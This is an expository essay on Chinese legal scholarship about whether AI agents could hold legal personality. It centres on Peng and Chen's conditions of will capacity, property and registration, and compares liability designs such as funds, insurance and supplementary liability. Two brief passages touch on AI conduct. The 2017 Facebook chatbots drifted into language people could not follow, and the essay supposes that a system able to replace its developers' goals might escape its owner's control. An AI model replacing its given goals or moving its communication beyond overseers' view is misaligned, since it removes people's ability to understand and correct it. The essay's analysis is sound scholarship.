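# Peng Chengxin and Chen Jidong on when an AI agent could be a legal person

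## The 2019 article and the dispute it entered

In 2019 the Chinese civil-law scholars Peng Chengxin (彭诚信) and Chen Jidong (陈吉栋) published "Factors to consider in the legal personality of AI agents" (论人工智能体法律人格的考量要素) in the second issue of that year's *Contemporary Law Review* (当代法学). The article is about when an AI agent could have legal personality, which would let it hold rights and owe duties in its own name. Most Chinese scholars had given a plain yes or no to whether AI agents could be legal persons. Peng and Chen found defects in both answers and set conditions instead. An AI agent would need a capacity for will and some property, and the legislator would have to provide a way to gain the status, such as registration.

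Writers in this debate used "AI agent" (人工智能体) to mean any artificial system that acts with some independence, including robots. The term now usually refers more narrowly to a language model that carries out tasks.

This outline of the argument comes second-hand from *人工智能民事主体资格论* ("On AI's qualification as a civil subject"), a December 2019 survey of the Chinese debate by Shi Guanbin (石冠彬), a law professor at Hainan University. Shi summarizes Peng and Chen's argument in one long sentence. The "substantive" conditions are will capacity and property, where will capacity means that an AI can create new algorithms by itself or free itself from the constraints of its existing ones. The "formal" condition is whether future legislation grants the status to every entity that meets fixed statutory requirements, as companies obtain it by registering. Shi's list ends with the Chinese equivalent of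 "and other factors", so it may be incomplete. Elsewhere Shi describes scholars who base the case for AI personality on social need, but does not attribute that criterion to Peng and Chen.

Shi traces the question to the American law professor Lawrence Solum, who worked through a series of thought experiments in 1992. Solum concluded that there would be good reason to treat an AI as a person if cognitive science showed that the processes behind its behaviour were relatively similar to those of a human mind. In China the subject became popular much later, after the Go program AlphaGo had beaten leading human players. In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a development plan for AI. Guo Shaofei (郭少飞, 2018), in *“电子人”法律主体论* ("On the electronic person as a legal subject"), quotes the plan's call to clarify the "legal subject" of AI and the related rights, duties and responsibilities.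 Shi describes a surge of publications from 2017 on.

Peng and Chen had already worked together on a Chinese edition of essays on robots and law collected by Ryan Calo, Michael Froomkin and Ian Kerr. Shanghai People's Publishing House published it in 2018, with Peng as chief editor and Chen as one of the translators. Wang Chunmei and Wang Jingjing (王春梅, 王菁菁, 2022), in *人工智能体私法人格制度构设* ("Constructing a system of private-law personality for AI agents"), cite the collection on social robots that communicate through social cues and imitate human emotions. They also cite its warning about the "humanoid robot trap", which they connect with defining human beings by their bodies.

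### Who counts as a person in Chinese civil law

Someone with legal personality can own a house, sign a contract, sue and be sued, while a thing cannot. If a delivery robot breaks a shop window, the shopkeeper claims against the company that runs the robot, or perhaps against its manufacturer. If the robot had legal personality, the shopkeeper might have a claim against the robot itself, but could recover only as much as the robot owned.

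Lawyers also distinguish legal personality, the capacity to hold rights, from the capacity to act on those rights. A newborn child can inherit a flat, but a guardian has to manage it. Human beings have legal personality regardless of their intelligence.

Chinese civil law has three kinds of subject: natural persons, legal persons and unincorporated organisations. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei (杨清望, 张磊, 2018), in *论人工智能的拟制法律人格* ("On a fictional legal personality for AI"), noted that the General Provisions of the Civil Law covered these three and made no provision for AI. The Civil Code, which replaced the General Provisions in January 2021, has the same three. Wang and Wang, writing after that change, proposed AI as an additional kind of subject, which they called a "technical person" (技术人).

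A natural person is a human being. A legal person (法人) is an organisation, such as a company, with rights, duties and assets separate from those of its members. An ordinary company's creditors can claim the company's assets but not, as a rule, the shareholders' savings. Unincorporated organisations, such as partnerships, also act in their own names, but they are less separate from their members, and creditors can claim against those members when the organisation cannot pay. "Legal person" in this technical sense is therefore narrower than "holder of legal personality", and an AI agent could in principle receive personality without becoming a 法人.

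Wang and Wang explain why the law sets different requirements for people and organisations to have legal personality. Human beings have it because of their equal worth, so it would be wrong to make it depend on wealth. Organisations have it because it makes trade easier and safer, and for them property is an important test. By this reasoning, Peng and Chen's property requirement places AI agents closer to companies than to people.

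### The electronic person

The subject view (主体说) is that AI should hold rights and duties. In 2018, Guo proposed one of its best-known Chinese versions, based on the "electronic person" (电子人), a machine or system that is built with electronic technology, has features of human intelligence and acts autonomously. Guo rejected the name "robot" because some robots are not intelligent and some intelligent systems have no mechanical body. Guo also distinguished electronic persons from the "electronic agents" of American commercial law, such as cash machines and automatic share-trading systems, on the ground that these only follow steps that people have fixed in advance.

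Guo's main reason was autonomy. Guo argued that even "weak" AI, which handles limited tasks and falls short of human intelligence overall, already judges, decides and acts to some extent on its own, within the framework its makers have set. Guo concluded that it is no longer an object wholly under human control, and that the law should stop classing it as one. Guo also argued that the range of legal subjects has changed over time and has sometimes included animals and lifeless things, so it could also include electronic persons.

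Guo also pointed to four official acts:

- In November 2010 Paro, a Japanese therapy robot in the shape of a baby seal, received an entry in a household register, with its inventor as father.
- In February 2016 the American road-safety regulator wrote to Google that the company's self-driving system could count as the "driver" under federal law.
- In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil-law rules for robots that mentioned a possible status of electronic person.
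- In October 2017 Saudi Arabia declared the talking robot Sophia a citizen.

These are weak precedents. The American regulator was answering a question about how vehicle safety standards applied to Google's cars, and a machine can be a "driver" for that purpose without being able to own anything. The European Parliament asked only that the option be explored in the long term, for the most sophisticated robots. Wang and Wang add that the European text described robot autonomy as purely technical and did not make robots liable for harm to others under the existing rules. Shi reports that Sophia's development team had planned the robot's displays of intelligence in advance. By Guo's own description, none of the four acts gave a machine assets or the power to settle a debt.

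A practical example supports Guo's case better. A care robot notices that household supplies are running low and orders good but expensive replacements. The person in its care thinks they cost too much. If the robot is an object, that person bears all the consequences of the purchase, trusts the robot less and spends more effort watching it. If the robot is an electronic person, it can count as the person's agent, and the rules of agency decide whether the purchase stands. Guo expected this to lower the cost of dealing through machines.

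If the rules of agency release the person in care because the robot exceeded its authority, the shop must seek any compensation from the robot, which may own nothing. Guo saw part of this problem, conceding that the responsibility of electronic persons was still unclear and that the law would have to sort out their property rights. But Guo treated this as a gap to fill later rather than an obstacle to recognising them as subjects.

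Other writers on this side proposed treating AI as an agent of human beings or giving it a limited legal personality. Shi finds that supporters of AI personality generally want only a limited form, with special rules on liability, and do not claim that AI is equal to human beings. Writers also use the labels inconsistently. Guo counts the electronic person as part of the subject view, while Wang and Wang call the same idea a "middle route" between full equality with humans and the status of a thing.

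### The artificial quasi-personality

On the object view (客体说), AI should remain a thing that people own and use. Yang Lixin, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, defended this view in 2018 using the term "artificial quasi-personality" (人工类人格). As Shi summarises the argument, an intelligent robot lacks the human body and brain that are the physiological elements of personality. It may have some consciousness, an independent will and even a social role of its own, but it should not have legal personality and can exist in law only as an object. "Quasi-personality" is the name for the status of this unusual object.

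The concessions make Yang's claim strong. Scholars who deny AI personality because present systems are too limited would have to reconsider if the systems improved, but Yang's reason would still apply however capable the software became. Yang and Fanaei used it again five years later in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law* (2023), finding that intelligent robots lack the biological elements of real personhood.

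Companies are the obvious counterexample, since they have neither bodies nor brains. Shi reports that other scholars on this side usually reply that a company is a collection of human beings and has an independent will, whereas a robot contains no people. That may well be a good distinction, but it shifts the argument from biology to whose will lies behind the entity's acts, which a defender of AI personality can at least begin to argue about.

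Supporters of the object view don't all treat AI as an ordinary tool either. Wang and Wang distinguish versions that class it as an advanced tool, as something comparable to an animal in its keeper's charge, or as a product for which makers and sellers are responsible. In a 2008 book, Yang had argued that many rules of property law had developed around the physical goods of an agricultural society and could not simply be applied to new kinds of thing. An object can therefore have its own rules. Wang and Wang use that idea for a purpose Yang would presumably reject. They want to move AI out of the class of ordinary things and into a special class with an ethical character, as a step towards making it a subject.

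### The case against both views

Shi reports that Peng and Chen found defects in both views, but does not give their reasons. *论机器人的法律人格* ("On the legal personality of robots"), published in Shanghai University's social-science journal in May 2018, had made the same criticism more explicitly. It argues that the object view cannot cope with the rapid development of robots and their growing intelligence, and that the subject view ignores the fact that AI was still weak AI. The journal's page credits the university's law school and no individual author, so nothing on it links these reasons to Peng or Chen.

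The object view fits the machines of 2018 but may not fit later ones, while the subject view may fit later machines but not those of 2018. The article proposed keeping AI as an object in principle and using a legal fiction in specific situations. A legal fiction is a rule that treats something, for a limited purpose, as what it otherwise is not. For example, Chinese law treats an unborn child as already able to hold rights in matters of inheritance. An AI system could likewise count as a subject in one kind of case and remain an object in all others.

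Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei also supported this compromise. In 2018 they proposed a fictional personality, though they wanted it to be independent. Human rights would take priority, and there would be a register modelled on the one for legal persons. A later article, *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* ("AI's status as a fictional legal subject, revisited"), treats the fiction approach as superior to both the subject view and the object view. It justifies the approach by analogy with human beings and by the human interests the new subject would serve.

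Peng and Chen were therefore not unusual in rejecting the two standard answers. Their conditions are more distinctive and suggest where they disagreed with each side, although this is an inference from Shi's summary. Guo took autonomy as sufficient ground for recognition and left property for later. Peng and Chen make property a substantive condition, so an autonomous system without assets would not qualify. Yang Lixin ruled AI out because it lacks a human body and brain. Will capacity, as Shi defines it, depends on what a system can do with its algorithms, so biology alone does not determine whether an AI has it.

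Peng and Chen's formal condition, that the legislator must create a procedure for granting legal status, separates them from both positions. Under this condition, neither a machine's abilities nor its lack of a brain would decide its status automatically. Their other conditions, will capacity and property, belong to a particular AI agent, whereas a fiction like the Shanghai article's applies to a type of situation, whichever system is involved. Under Peng and Chen's conditions, two care robots that place the same order could therefore have different legal status.

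## Will capacity: can the system go beyond its own algorithms?

According to Shi's summary, a system would apparently have will capacity (意志能力) if it could either create new algorithms or escape existing ones. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer follows to get from an input to a result.

Shi gives no reasons for the definition. Peng and Chen's argument probably ran something like this:

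1. A holder of rights and duties must be able to decide how to act on them, which takes a will.
2. An AI agent acts by running algorithms.
3. If people supplied the algorithms and the agent can only carry them out, its acts reflect the will of those people.
4. So an AI agent has a will of its own only if it can produce algorithms that people did not supply, or stop following the ones they did.

These steps are a reconstruction from the definition and from what other Chinese lawyers were writing at the time.

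The link between personality and will is familiar from contract law. A sale binds the buyer and seller because both declared that they wanted it, and a court can set aside a contract that someone signed under threat. Feng Jie (冯洁, 2019), a law lecturer in Tianjin, defended the link at length in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* ("A jurisprudential reflection on the legal status of AI agents"), published in *Oriental Law* (东方法学). Feng argues that people can use a right only if they know that they have it and what others owe them, and can choose whether to act. People who owe a duty have no such choice, but they must know that it exists and be able to adjust their conduct when they think about the penalty. The law works by influencing conduct in this way, so its subjects need a will that can respond. Like Peng and Chen, Feng calls this ability 意志能力, but Feng does not cite their article, which had come out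 earlier that year, and Peng and Chen may have had different reasons.

Shi reports a separate argument, made by Xu Wen in 2018, that algorithms should be the basis for judging AI personality. Xu thought that tests of cognition and morality were too centred on human beings, and that tests such as vulnerability or the ability to feel pain were too hard for courts to apply. Peng and Chen may have had a similar motive, since an expert witness can examine a system's code and training records but not its inner life.

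The reconstructed argument assumes that an act which reflects other people's will cannot also count as the agent's own. Shi does not accept this. On Shi's view, the law could treat the output of a human-made program as a declaration of intent that derives from human will, and this would not prevent the agent from having legal personality. An AI agent would then not need to go beyond its algorithms.

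### What the definition leaves out

A system can be very capable without having will capacity. For example, a chess program that searches millions of positions by a fixed method can beat any human player without departing from that method.

The definition also doesn't mention consciousness, unlike much of the case against AI personality. Ye Liangfang (叶良芳), a law professor at Zhejiang University, argues in *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* ("Is AI a fit subject of criminal responsibility?") that AI can neither develop consciousness by itself nor receive it from outside, and so cannot have free will. Liu Lianjun (刘练军), in *人工智能法律主体论的法理反思* ("Legal reflection on the theory of AI as a legal subject"), denies that AI has a will in the psychological sense. Both could accept that a system writes new algorithms and still deny that it wants anything. Peng and Chen's "will" must therefore be a technical term, narrower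 than the everyday word.

Unpredictable behaviour does not show will capacity either, although Wang and Wang connect the unpredictability of AI's results with its "relative independence". In *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* ("On the legal personality of intelligent robots"), Sun Zhanli (孙占利, 2018), a law professor in Guangdong, gives the example of two Facebook chatbots that in 2017 began to negotiate with each other in language people could not follow. Facebook's researchers had trained the bots to make good deals but had not rewarded them for keeping to normal English. The strange language was an unplanned result of this training, and the bots had not gone beyond it.

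Technical autonomy is also a weaker condition. The European text on robots, as quoted by Wang and Wang, defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out in the outside world, independently of external control or influence. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans its own route has some autonomy of this kind, even if it can never change the way it plans. The title of Gennady Uvarkin's article *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта* (2026) uses different Russian words for the autonomy of a person and that of an AI system. According to its subtitle, the article explains why the law will not recognise "systems of algorithmic computation" as subjects.

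### Three systems

Shi's summary of Peng and Chen contains no worked examples. The applications below are new and not theirs.

A shop's stock program might order 50 boxes of printer paper whenever fewer than 20 remain. Nobody approves the individual orders, so the program has some technical autonomy, but it has no will capacity because it creates no algorithms and cannot depart from the one it has. If a faulty sensor kept reporting an empty shelf, the program might order 5,000 boxes overnight. This would surprise the owner, but the program would only be applying its rule to a false count. Shi reports that opponents of AI personality make a related argument, that people go wrong because they have wills, whereas an AI's mistake is just a bug in the execution of its algorithm.

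AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of the Go program AlphaGo, is a harder case. It learned by playing against itself, using a training procedure its developers wrote. The procedure repeatedly adjusted the program's numerical parameters to make it better at choosing moves and predicting winners, but the procedure stayed the same during training.

Whether AlphaGo Zero created a new algorithm depends on what counts as one. Wang and Wang describe deep learning as a process in which people set the framework while the system forms its own internal rules and derives further rules from data. By that description, AlphaGo Zero produced a method of playing Go that no person had written. But an email filter that learns to recognise spam also produces its own rules, so this condition does little to narrow down the candidates for legal personality. It seems better to count the training procedure as the algorithm.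 AlphaGo Zero fails this stricter test because it could not change how it learned or choose a goal other than winning.

A more recent system seems at first to meet the definition easily. On October 6, 2026, the American company OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for the Fourier transform, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed that month in "The Mathocalypse". The Fourier transform breaks a signal, such as a sound recording, into the frequencies that make it up. For n data points, the usual fast method takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n log n, and the new algorithms take very slightly fewer.

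Shi's wording, read literally, covers this, since the algorithms are new and an AI system produced them, but the words "by itself" leave some doubt. Sun wrote in 2018 that AI could analyse and solve problems but could not yet raise them on its own. If OpenAI's staff chose the problem, the system only found the method for solving it.

A larger difficulty is that a faster Fourier transform changes how computers can process signals, but not how the system that found it behaves. A language model that writes an algorithm ordinarily keeps the same parameters and will treat the next instruction as it would have before. On the argument reconstructed above, an agent's will has to show in what governs its own conduct, so producing a new algorithm is not enough. The system would have to be able to change the algorithm that governs it.

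Even that may be too easy to satisfy. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they copy themselves to avoid detection, and nobody would credit them with a will. They follow a rewriting method their authors built in. The same is true to some extent of any self-modifying program, because some earlier algorithm produces each change. A system could never free itself from algorithms altogether. People are in a similar position, since nobody chooses the character with which they make their first decisions.

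A workable test would have to require less, perhaps only that a system can replace the goals its developers gave it and act on the new ones. The Fourier algorithms are not evidence of that ability. A system that had it might also be beyond its owner's control. Shi thinks that human law could not reach an AI with truly independent thought, and that making rules for it would be foolish. If so, granting legal personality would achieve least for the systems with the best claim to will capacity.

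It is also unclear what would have the capacity. In *论人工智能民事主体资格之否定* ("The discussion on the denial of civil subject qualification of artificial intelligence"), Chen Simin and Cai Chang (陈思敏, 蔡唱, 2024) argue that AI cannot act in its own name because it can be copied and lacks individual differences. If a thousand copies of a model are running and one replaces its goals, presumably only that copy meets the condition. A court would need a way to tell it from the others.

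### Sun's test: consciousness and the expression of intent

Sun instead proposed that, under the legal thinking of the time, an intelligent robot would need "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识) and the ability to express intent (表意能力). Sun saw no remaining technical obstacle to expressing intent. Even the stock program sends an order that a supplier can read and accept.

It is harder to say whether the intent is the robot's own. Sun thinks this depends partly on consciousness and partly on whether people already accept the robot as a member of society. Sun noticed that this risks being circular, because the independence of the robot's statements was supposed to help decide whether it should have that standing.

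Sun also had doubts about using human consciousness as the standard. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman passed a version of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people that it is human, and critics immediately disputed what this proved. The human brain is partly a black box too, yet people have always considered one another conscious. Sun suggested that a robot's "humanisation" (人性化) might be an alternative standard, partly because it could ease fears about what robots with legal personality would do to people.

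In the meantime, Sun would let a system that is no longer wholly under human control hold particular interests, such as the copyright in poems by Microsoft's chatbot Xiaobing (小冰). Sun thinks giving the chatbot the copyright would indirectly put the poems in the public domain.

Peng and Chen's definition has a practical advantage, because engineers can at least investigate whether a system changes its own algorithms. But even if it does, a court could not tell from this whether the system is conscious, so the definition would not satisfy people who think only conscious beings can hold rights.

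### Feng's comparison with animals

Feng requires both a real will capacity and a legal qualification to hold rights and duties for legal personality. Slaves in slave-owning societies had the capacity, but the law denied them the qualification, so they were not legal persons. Under Peng and Chen's scheme, an AI agent with will capacity would likewise still need recognition from the legislator.

Feng thinks animals are a better comparison for robots than companies are, although supporters of AI personality often compare robots to companies. A company acts through people, such as its directors, whose decisions the law attributes to the company. No one acts for a robot in this way. It acts through its own processes, and the law attributes the results to the people behind it.

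Feng then considers chimpanzees, which can recognise themselves in mirrors, cooperate and grieve. A chimpanzee that is hit for taking another's banana will learn not to do it again. In Feng's view, it has learned what happens when it takes bananas, without learning that it ought not to take them. Human beings can grasp rules about what they ought to do. They also understand that the same signature can mean a marriage in one place and a transfer of property in another.

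Feng concedes that learning systems can derive their own rules from data, find their own ways to reach a goal and correct themselves after negative feedback. That is close to what Peng and Chen seem to require, but Feng denies that it amounts to the will a legal subject needs, because the rules are only regularities. A system that assists judges might match a new case to thousands of earlier ones and report the usual sentence without understanding why like cases deserve like treatment. By Feng's standard, the Fourier algorithms are irrelevant, because a system could go on inventing algorithms indefinitely without grasping that it ought to keep a promise.

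This is a strong objection to the definition, although Feng's account of machines is dated. Feng wrote that for a robot, rights and duties were only a difference between 0 and 1 in its programming. Current language models can explain why a signature on a marriage certificate differs from one on a receipt, and can discuss whether a criminal sentence is fair. Feng could answer that they only reproduce patterns from human writing. But if no behaviour could count as evidence that a system understands norms, Feng's condition would be as hard to apply as Sun's.

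### People without the capacity to act

Under Chinese law, children under eight and adults who cannot understand their own conduct are legal persons, even though they have no capacity to act. Shi uses such cases against scholars who say that a legal subject must have intellect, feeling and spirit. The same cases are equally a problem for a test of will, because a week-old baby cannot decide how to use a right or create an algorithm.

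One reply is that humans have legal personality on a different basis, the equal worth that Wang and Wang point to. A legislator could therefore require will capacity of AI agents but not of babies. This reply keeps the test but undermines part of the argument for it, because if babies can hold rights, holding rights does not in itself require a will. Someone has to exercise those rights, but a guardian can do that.

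A later article, *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* ("Rethinking on establishing the legal subject status of artificial intelligence"), proposes treating AI agents as persons with limited capacity, the category that Chinese law uses for older children, and putting them under guardianship. A legislator could appoint a representative for a robot, so Feng's remark that nobody represents a robot in the way that directors represent a company does not rebut this proposal. Peng and Chen would need to explain why an AI agent must have its own will when a child or a company can rely on someone else's. Perhaps the best explanation is that a guardian who made every decision for an AI agent would be hard to distinguish from its owner.

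## Property and registration: who pays when an AI agent causes harm?

Will capacity might show that an act was the AI agent's own, but an agent that owns nothing can't pay compensation. This is probably why Peng and Chen require property (物质财产) as well as will capacity. Shi mentions the property requirement in summarizing their view, but doesn't say how much property an AI agent would need or where it would come from.

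Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei had described the problem a year earlier as a dilemma. If AI has legal personality, a victim can claim against it directly without tracing the people behind it. But they did not expect AI to own assets as people and companies do, so people would still have to pay part of the compensation. They suggested that an AI could answer for its acts in other ways, which they compared to the corporal punishments of feudal times, when many offenders had no money. An authority could rewrite its program, delete one of its functions or scrap it. Such measures may prevent further harm, but they do not compensate the victim. *人工智能自主交易行为的私法规制* ("Private law regulation of the autonomous trading behavior of artificial intelligence", 2024) lists similar measures, but adds them to compensation from the AI's own assets.

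### Where the assets would come from

If an AI agent had to own assets before it could become a legal person, it could never qualify, because until then it is legally a thing, and things cannot own property. Company law avoids this problem by having founders commit money in advance, which the company acquires when it comes into existence. Wang and Wang expect the same for AI, whose initial assets can only come from an owner or manager. Later earnings could add to them.

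The comparison with companies also makes the property requirement less demanding than it looks. In *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎* ("The asset basis for sharing liability in self-driving car accidents", 2020), Feng Jue, a different scholar from the Feng Jie who wrote about will, quotes the drafters of the German Civil Code, who treated being a legal person and having the capacity for property as the same thing. A company must be able to own things separately from its members, but it need not own much. Wang and Wang note that legislators have been lowering minimum capital requirements and letting shareholders promise money instead of paying it at once. China has since tightened its rules somewhat by requiring shareholders in limited liability companies formed from July 2024 to pay what they promised within five years. An AI agent that only had to match a company might therefore qualify with very little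 property.

Feng Jue also warns against concluding that anything with assets is a person. In French legal theory, even a newborn with no possessions has a "patrimony", because the newborn is a person and can hold one. Personality comes first, and property is its outward expression. Peng and Chen's scheme is compatible with this, since assets without will capacity would not be enough for personhood.

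Wang and Wang think classing AI as a 法人 (legal person) would be a stretch, partly because a company, unlike AI, acts through people. Feng Jie also stressed this difference. Liu denies that AI has a will and adds that, unlike a company, it has no purpose of its own and cannot govern itself.

Company law restricts what shareholders may take out of the company, partly to protect creditors. Under Shi's proposal, the owner would hold a robot's earnings on its behalf and could dispose of them, so the robot's creditors would be less protected than a company's unless the legislator added similar restrictions.

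### Registration or permission

Formal recognition is up to the legislator. Shi uses the term 准则主义 for registration under fixed statutory conditions. The registrar cannot refuse an applicant that meets those conditions on the ground that one more company or AI person seems undesirable. A bank, unlike an ordinary company, first needs permission from the financial regulator, which must judge that particular application. Saudi Arabia had even more discretion when it granted citizenship to the robot Sophia, since it set no conditions that another robot could try to meet.

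Registration lets developers know in advance what they must do, and it treats similar systems alike. But an official has to be able to check the conditions. An insurance certificate or a bank statement is easy to check, but will capacity is hard to verify, and a software update might create or remove it the day after registration. A laboratory could test each system and retest it after major updates, though its experts would then have much of the discretion that fixed conditions should remove.

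Yang and Zhang avoid the difficulty with a simpler kind of registration. Each lawfully produced AI would receive a unique number, like the one on an identity card, and a certificate stating its permitted uses and the people responsible for each stage of its making. A victim could use the certificate to find the people who have to pay. The AI would not need will capacity or assets to be registered, so the register might include even the shop's stock program, which Peng and Chen's conditions would exclude.

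### All three conditions, or a balance?

The title of Peng and Chen's article includes the phrase "factors to consider" (考量要素), which suggests that the factors are weighed together. If so, an AI agent with a strong capacity for will might qualify despite having few assets. Shi calls the same items "requirements" (要件) and says that the formal one needs to be considered in addition to the two substantive ones. This suggests that an agent must meet all three, though Shi does not say so explicitly.

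The stricter reading fits registration better. An official who applies fixed conditions cannot let an impressive algorithm make up for an empty account, because that would take the kind of judgement used in a system of permission. The formal condition cannot be outweighed in any case, because without a statute there is no register to join. A legislator could still require more insurance for less predictable systems if the statute set the scale in advance.

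### Three designs

Xu Zhongyuan, who is not the Xu Wen of the algorithm test, proposed an "instrumental personality" (工具性人格) for intelligent robots. As Shi reports the argument, AI would receive legal personality for the same reason as companies, because this serves human interests, and the grant would imply nothing about its moral worth. Feng Jue describes how this would work for self-driving cars. Manufacturers, developers and drivers would set up a fund, which would count as the car's own assets and pay for the accidents it caused. (Feng's Japanese text calls the fund "venture capital", probably a mistranslation of a Chinese term for a risk fund.)

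Shi would instead use compulsory insurance, and regards AI personality as possible but not urgent. A robot would leave the factory with a fixed amount of liability cover, which would serve the same purpose as a company's registered capital. After an accident, compensation would come first from the insurance, to protect the people who had invested in the robot, and then from the robot's earnings. The owner could then insure it again. If insurers refused, the robot could no longer take part in civil transactions, and an owner who let it do so anyway would be jointly liable for all the consequences.

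Wang and Wang developed their "technical person" separately and do not cite Peng and Chen's 2019 article. A technical person would gain legal capacity when it is registered and lose it when it is removed from the register. It could buy, sell and owe money but could not marry or adopt. The owner or manager would have to contribute some assets, but the statute need not set a minimum, so as to encourage the industry.

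In return, the owner or manager would have supplementary liability, a duty to pay what the technical person's own assets did not cover. Wang and Wang took this from the rules for unincorporated organisations. They think it fair because everything a technical person gains ends up with its owner or manager. But since AI can be unpredictable, they would let the legislature cap the amount.

### A delivery robot and 800,000 yuan

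Suppose a delivery robot starts a fire in a shop and causes 800,000 yuan of damage. Insurance or a fund covers 500,000 yuan, and the robot has 100,000 yuan of earnings in its account. That leaves 200,000 yuan unpaid.

| Rule | Robot's insurance or fund and earnings | Owner | Shopkeeper's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability | 600,000 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Supplementary liability | 600,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
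| Supplementary liability capped at 150,000 | 600,000 | 150,000 | 50,000 |

Under separate liability, the owner, like a shareholder, can lose only what is in the robot's account. Shi's design seems to lead to this result for an insured robot, because it makes the robot liable for its own debts. If the owner had sent the robot out uninsured, the shopkeeper could claim the full 800,000 yuan from the owner. The shopkeeper would also not recover the full amount from Xu's fund if nobody had to top it up.

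Feng Jue mentions an economic test from a 2016 article by Fang Shaokun and Zhang Xuxin. The test is that a new kind of legal subject should at least not make any particular group worse off. Separate liability fails this test if the owner would have had to pay the whole 800,000 yuan when the robot was legally a thing, because it moves 200,000 yuan of the loss to the shopkeeper.

Supplementary liability avoids this as long as the owner can pay. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* proposes putting AI agents under guardianship, which might work much the same way. Under the Civil Code, compensation for harm done by a child comes first from any assets the child has, and the guardian pays the rest.

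A cap of 200,000 yuan or more would make no difference to the shopkeeper here, while a cap of zero would amount to separate liability. Caps matter more when the robot has few assets. If the owner had registered it with 10,000 yuan instead of 500,000, the owner would owe 690,000 yuan without a cap and the shopkeeper would still lose nothing, but a cap of 150,000 would leave the shopkeeper with a loss of 540,000. Wang and Wang's two concessions to the industry, no minimum assets and a possible cap, are therefore much riskier together than separately.

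The owner might also withdraw the 100,000 yuan of earnings before the accident. The owner would gain nothing from this under uncapped supplementary liability, because the shortfall the owner must cover would grow by the same amount. The shopkeeper would lose another 100,000 yuan under separate liability. Shi proposes that earnings the owner holds for the robot automatically become available to victims, but does not say whether an owner must replace money already spent.

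### Feng Jue's objection

Feng Jue judges instrumental personality by its own standard, usefulness, and doubts that giving each self-driving car its own assets would be useful. Debtors normally answer for their debts with everything they own. Setting some of it apart can harm creditors, so the law needs a reason to allow it. With companies, the reason is that separate assets make it easier to collect capital from many people and use it. Giving each car its own assets does the opposite by dividing a large pool of money into many small ones.

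A company that ran 1,000 delivery robots and had to set aside 500,000 yuan for each would tie up 500 million yuan. If one robot then caused the fire in the shop, its 500,000 yuan would soon run out, and the shopkeeper could not touch the 499.5 million set aside for the others. Insurance works better because many owners pay small premiums, which together cover whichever accidents happen. Feng Jue points out that even the European Parliament's resolution on robots considered one fund for all robots or one for each category, not one for each robot.

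Supporters of separate assets can appeal to Roman law. The head of a Roman household could give a son or a slave a *peculium*, a stock of assets to trade with, and was then liable for the resulting debts only up to its value. Ugo Pagallo, who writes on law and robots, has suggested a digital version. Feng Jue replies that a *peculium* was working capital managed by a human who could reason about how to use it, whereas a car's liability money would mostly sit unused until an accident. A driverless taxi could earn fares and pay for its upkeep, but running 1,000 taxis as one fleet would probably be cheaper than running them as 1,000 separate traders.

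This reply is weaker for an AI agent whose job is to buy and sell, since it could use its assets. Feng Jue thought machines were still a long way from ordinary dealings with strangers, in which they would choose a trading partner and negotiate terms. Agents built on language models can now do some of this.

The objection applies to Xu's fund if each car has its own. A fund shared by all cars would spread the risk, but it would no longer be any one car's property, and Feng Jue has further doubts about shared funds. The American fund for vaccine injuries works because serious reactions are rare and fairly evenly spread, so a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose protects against brings in roughly what the fund needs. A software fault or network failure could make many cars crash on the same day, so a fund for cars would tend to be too large or too small. Feng Jue also worries that replacing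 liability with a fund too early would give manufacturers less reason to make their cars safer.

Shi's insurance avoids leaving money idle, because the owner pays a premium and the insurer pools the risk. But the limit still applies to each robot separately, so the shopkeeper is still 200,000 yuan short. A software fault that affected many robots at once could also strain insurers. And an owner can buy liability insurance for a robot that is not a legal person.

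Wang and Wang's design answers more of the objection. It sets no minimum, so little money has to sit idle, and no cap, so the shopkeeper can claim against the owner's other assets. But Feng Jue wants manufacturers to remain liable with all their assets, and the owner of a delivery robot may be a small business that cannot pay 200,000 yuan. Someone would also have to keep a register entry and a separate account for every robot, even though the shopkeeper would often still have to claim from the owner.

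How far Feng Jue's objection applies to Peng and Chen depends on what would count as property. It would apply in full if every AI agent had to hold a large sum in cash, and much less if an insurance policy were enough.

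## Does the law need AI persons? The authors' conclusion and the replies

Peng and Chen's conclusion is conditional. Shi does not report whether they thought any machine of 2019 met the conditions, or what they wanted courts to do in the meantime. But no AI agent could have met the formal condition that year, however capable or well insured it was, because Chinese statute offered AI agents no way to register as subjects.

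This leaves the decision to future legislators. The conditions specify which AI agents could have legal personality, but not why anyone should want to grant it. Social need would be an obvious reason, but Shi does not list it as a factor. It is unclear whether either author has changed position since.

Shi treats the article as an exception to the two main camps and sorts the rest of the literature into those camps. Shi neither adopts nor disputes the article's conditions. Later work on the same question by Feng Jie and by Wang and Wang does not cite the article. Some later proposals address similar issues, but this is not evidence that the article influenced them. For example, *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* calls for rules on how an AI subject comes into being and ends, who supervises it, what it owns and how it pays.

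Li Ling, Bai Shuoyang and Xiong Siqi (李凌, 白硕扬, 熊思琪, 2025) argue in *生成式人工智能主体资质的本体论辨析* ("An ontological analysis of generative AI's qualification as a subject") that both sides of the debate mostly weigh usefulness against the state of technology and never ask what makes something a subject. They conclude on humanist grounds that generative AI cannot be one. Their criticism would apply to Peng and Chen, whether or not it was aimed at them, because Peng and Chen's conditions concern only what a machine can do, what it owns and what the statute provides. But the criticism assumes that a legal subject must also be a subject in the philosophical sense, and companies are legal subjects without being philosophical ones.

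### Shi's argument: possible but not urgent

Shi first answers the theoretical objections. Some scholars appeal to Kant's principle that human beings are ends and not mere tools, and fear that treating machines as persons would lower the standing of people. Shi replies that companies have always been tools for making money, and their legal personality has not degraded anyone. Other scholars argue that law exists for beings with both desires and reason, who can therefore choose to do wrong. Shi answers that rules about AI would still ultimately govern relations between people. That reply weakens Shi's case, because if people are on both ends of every relation, the law could address them directly and leave the machine out.

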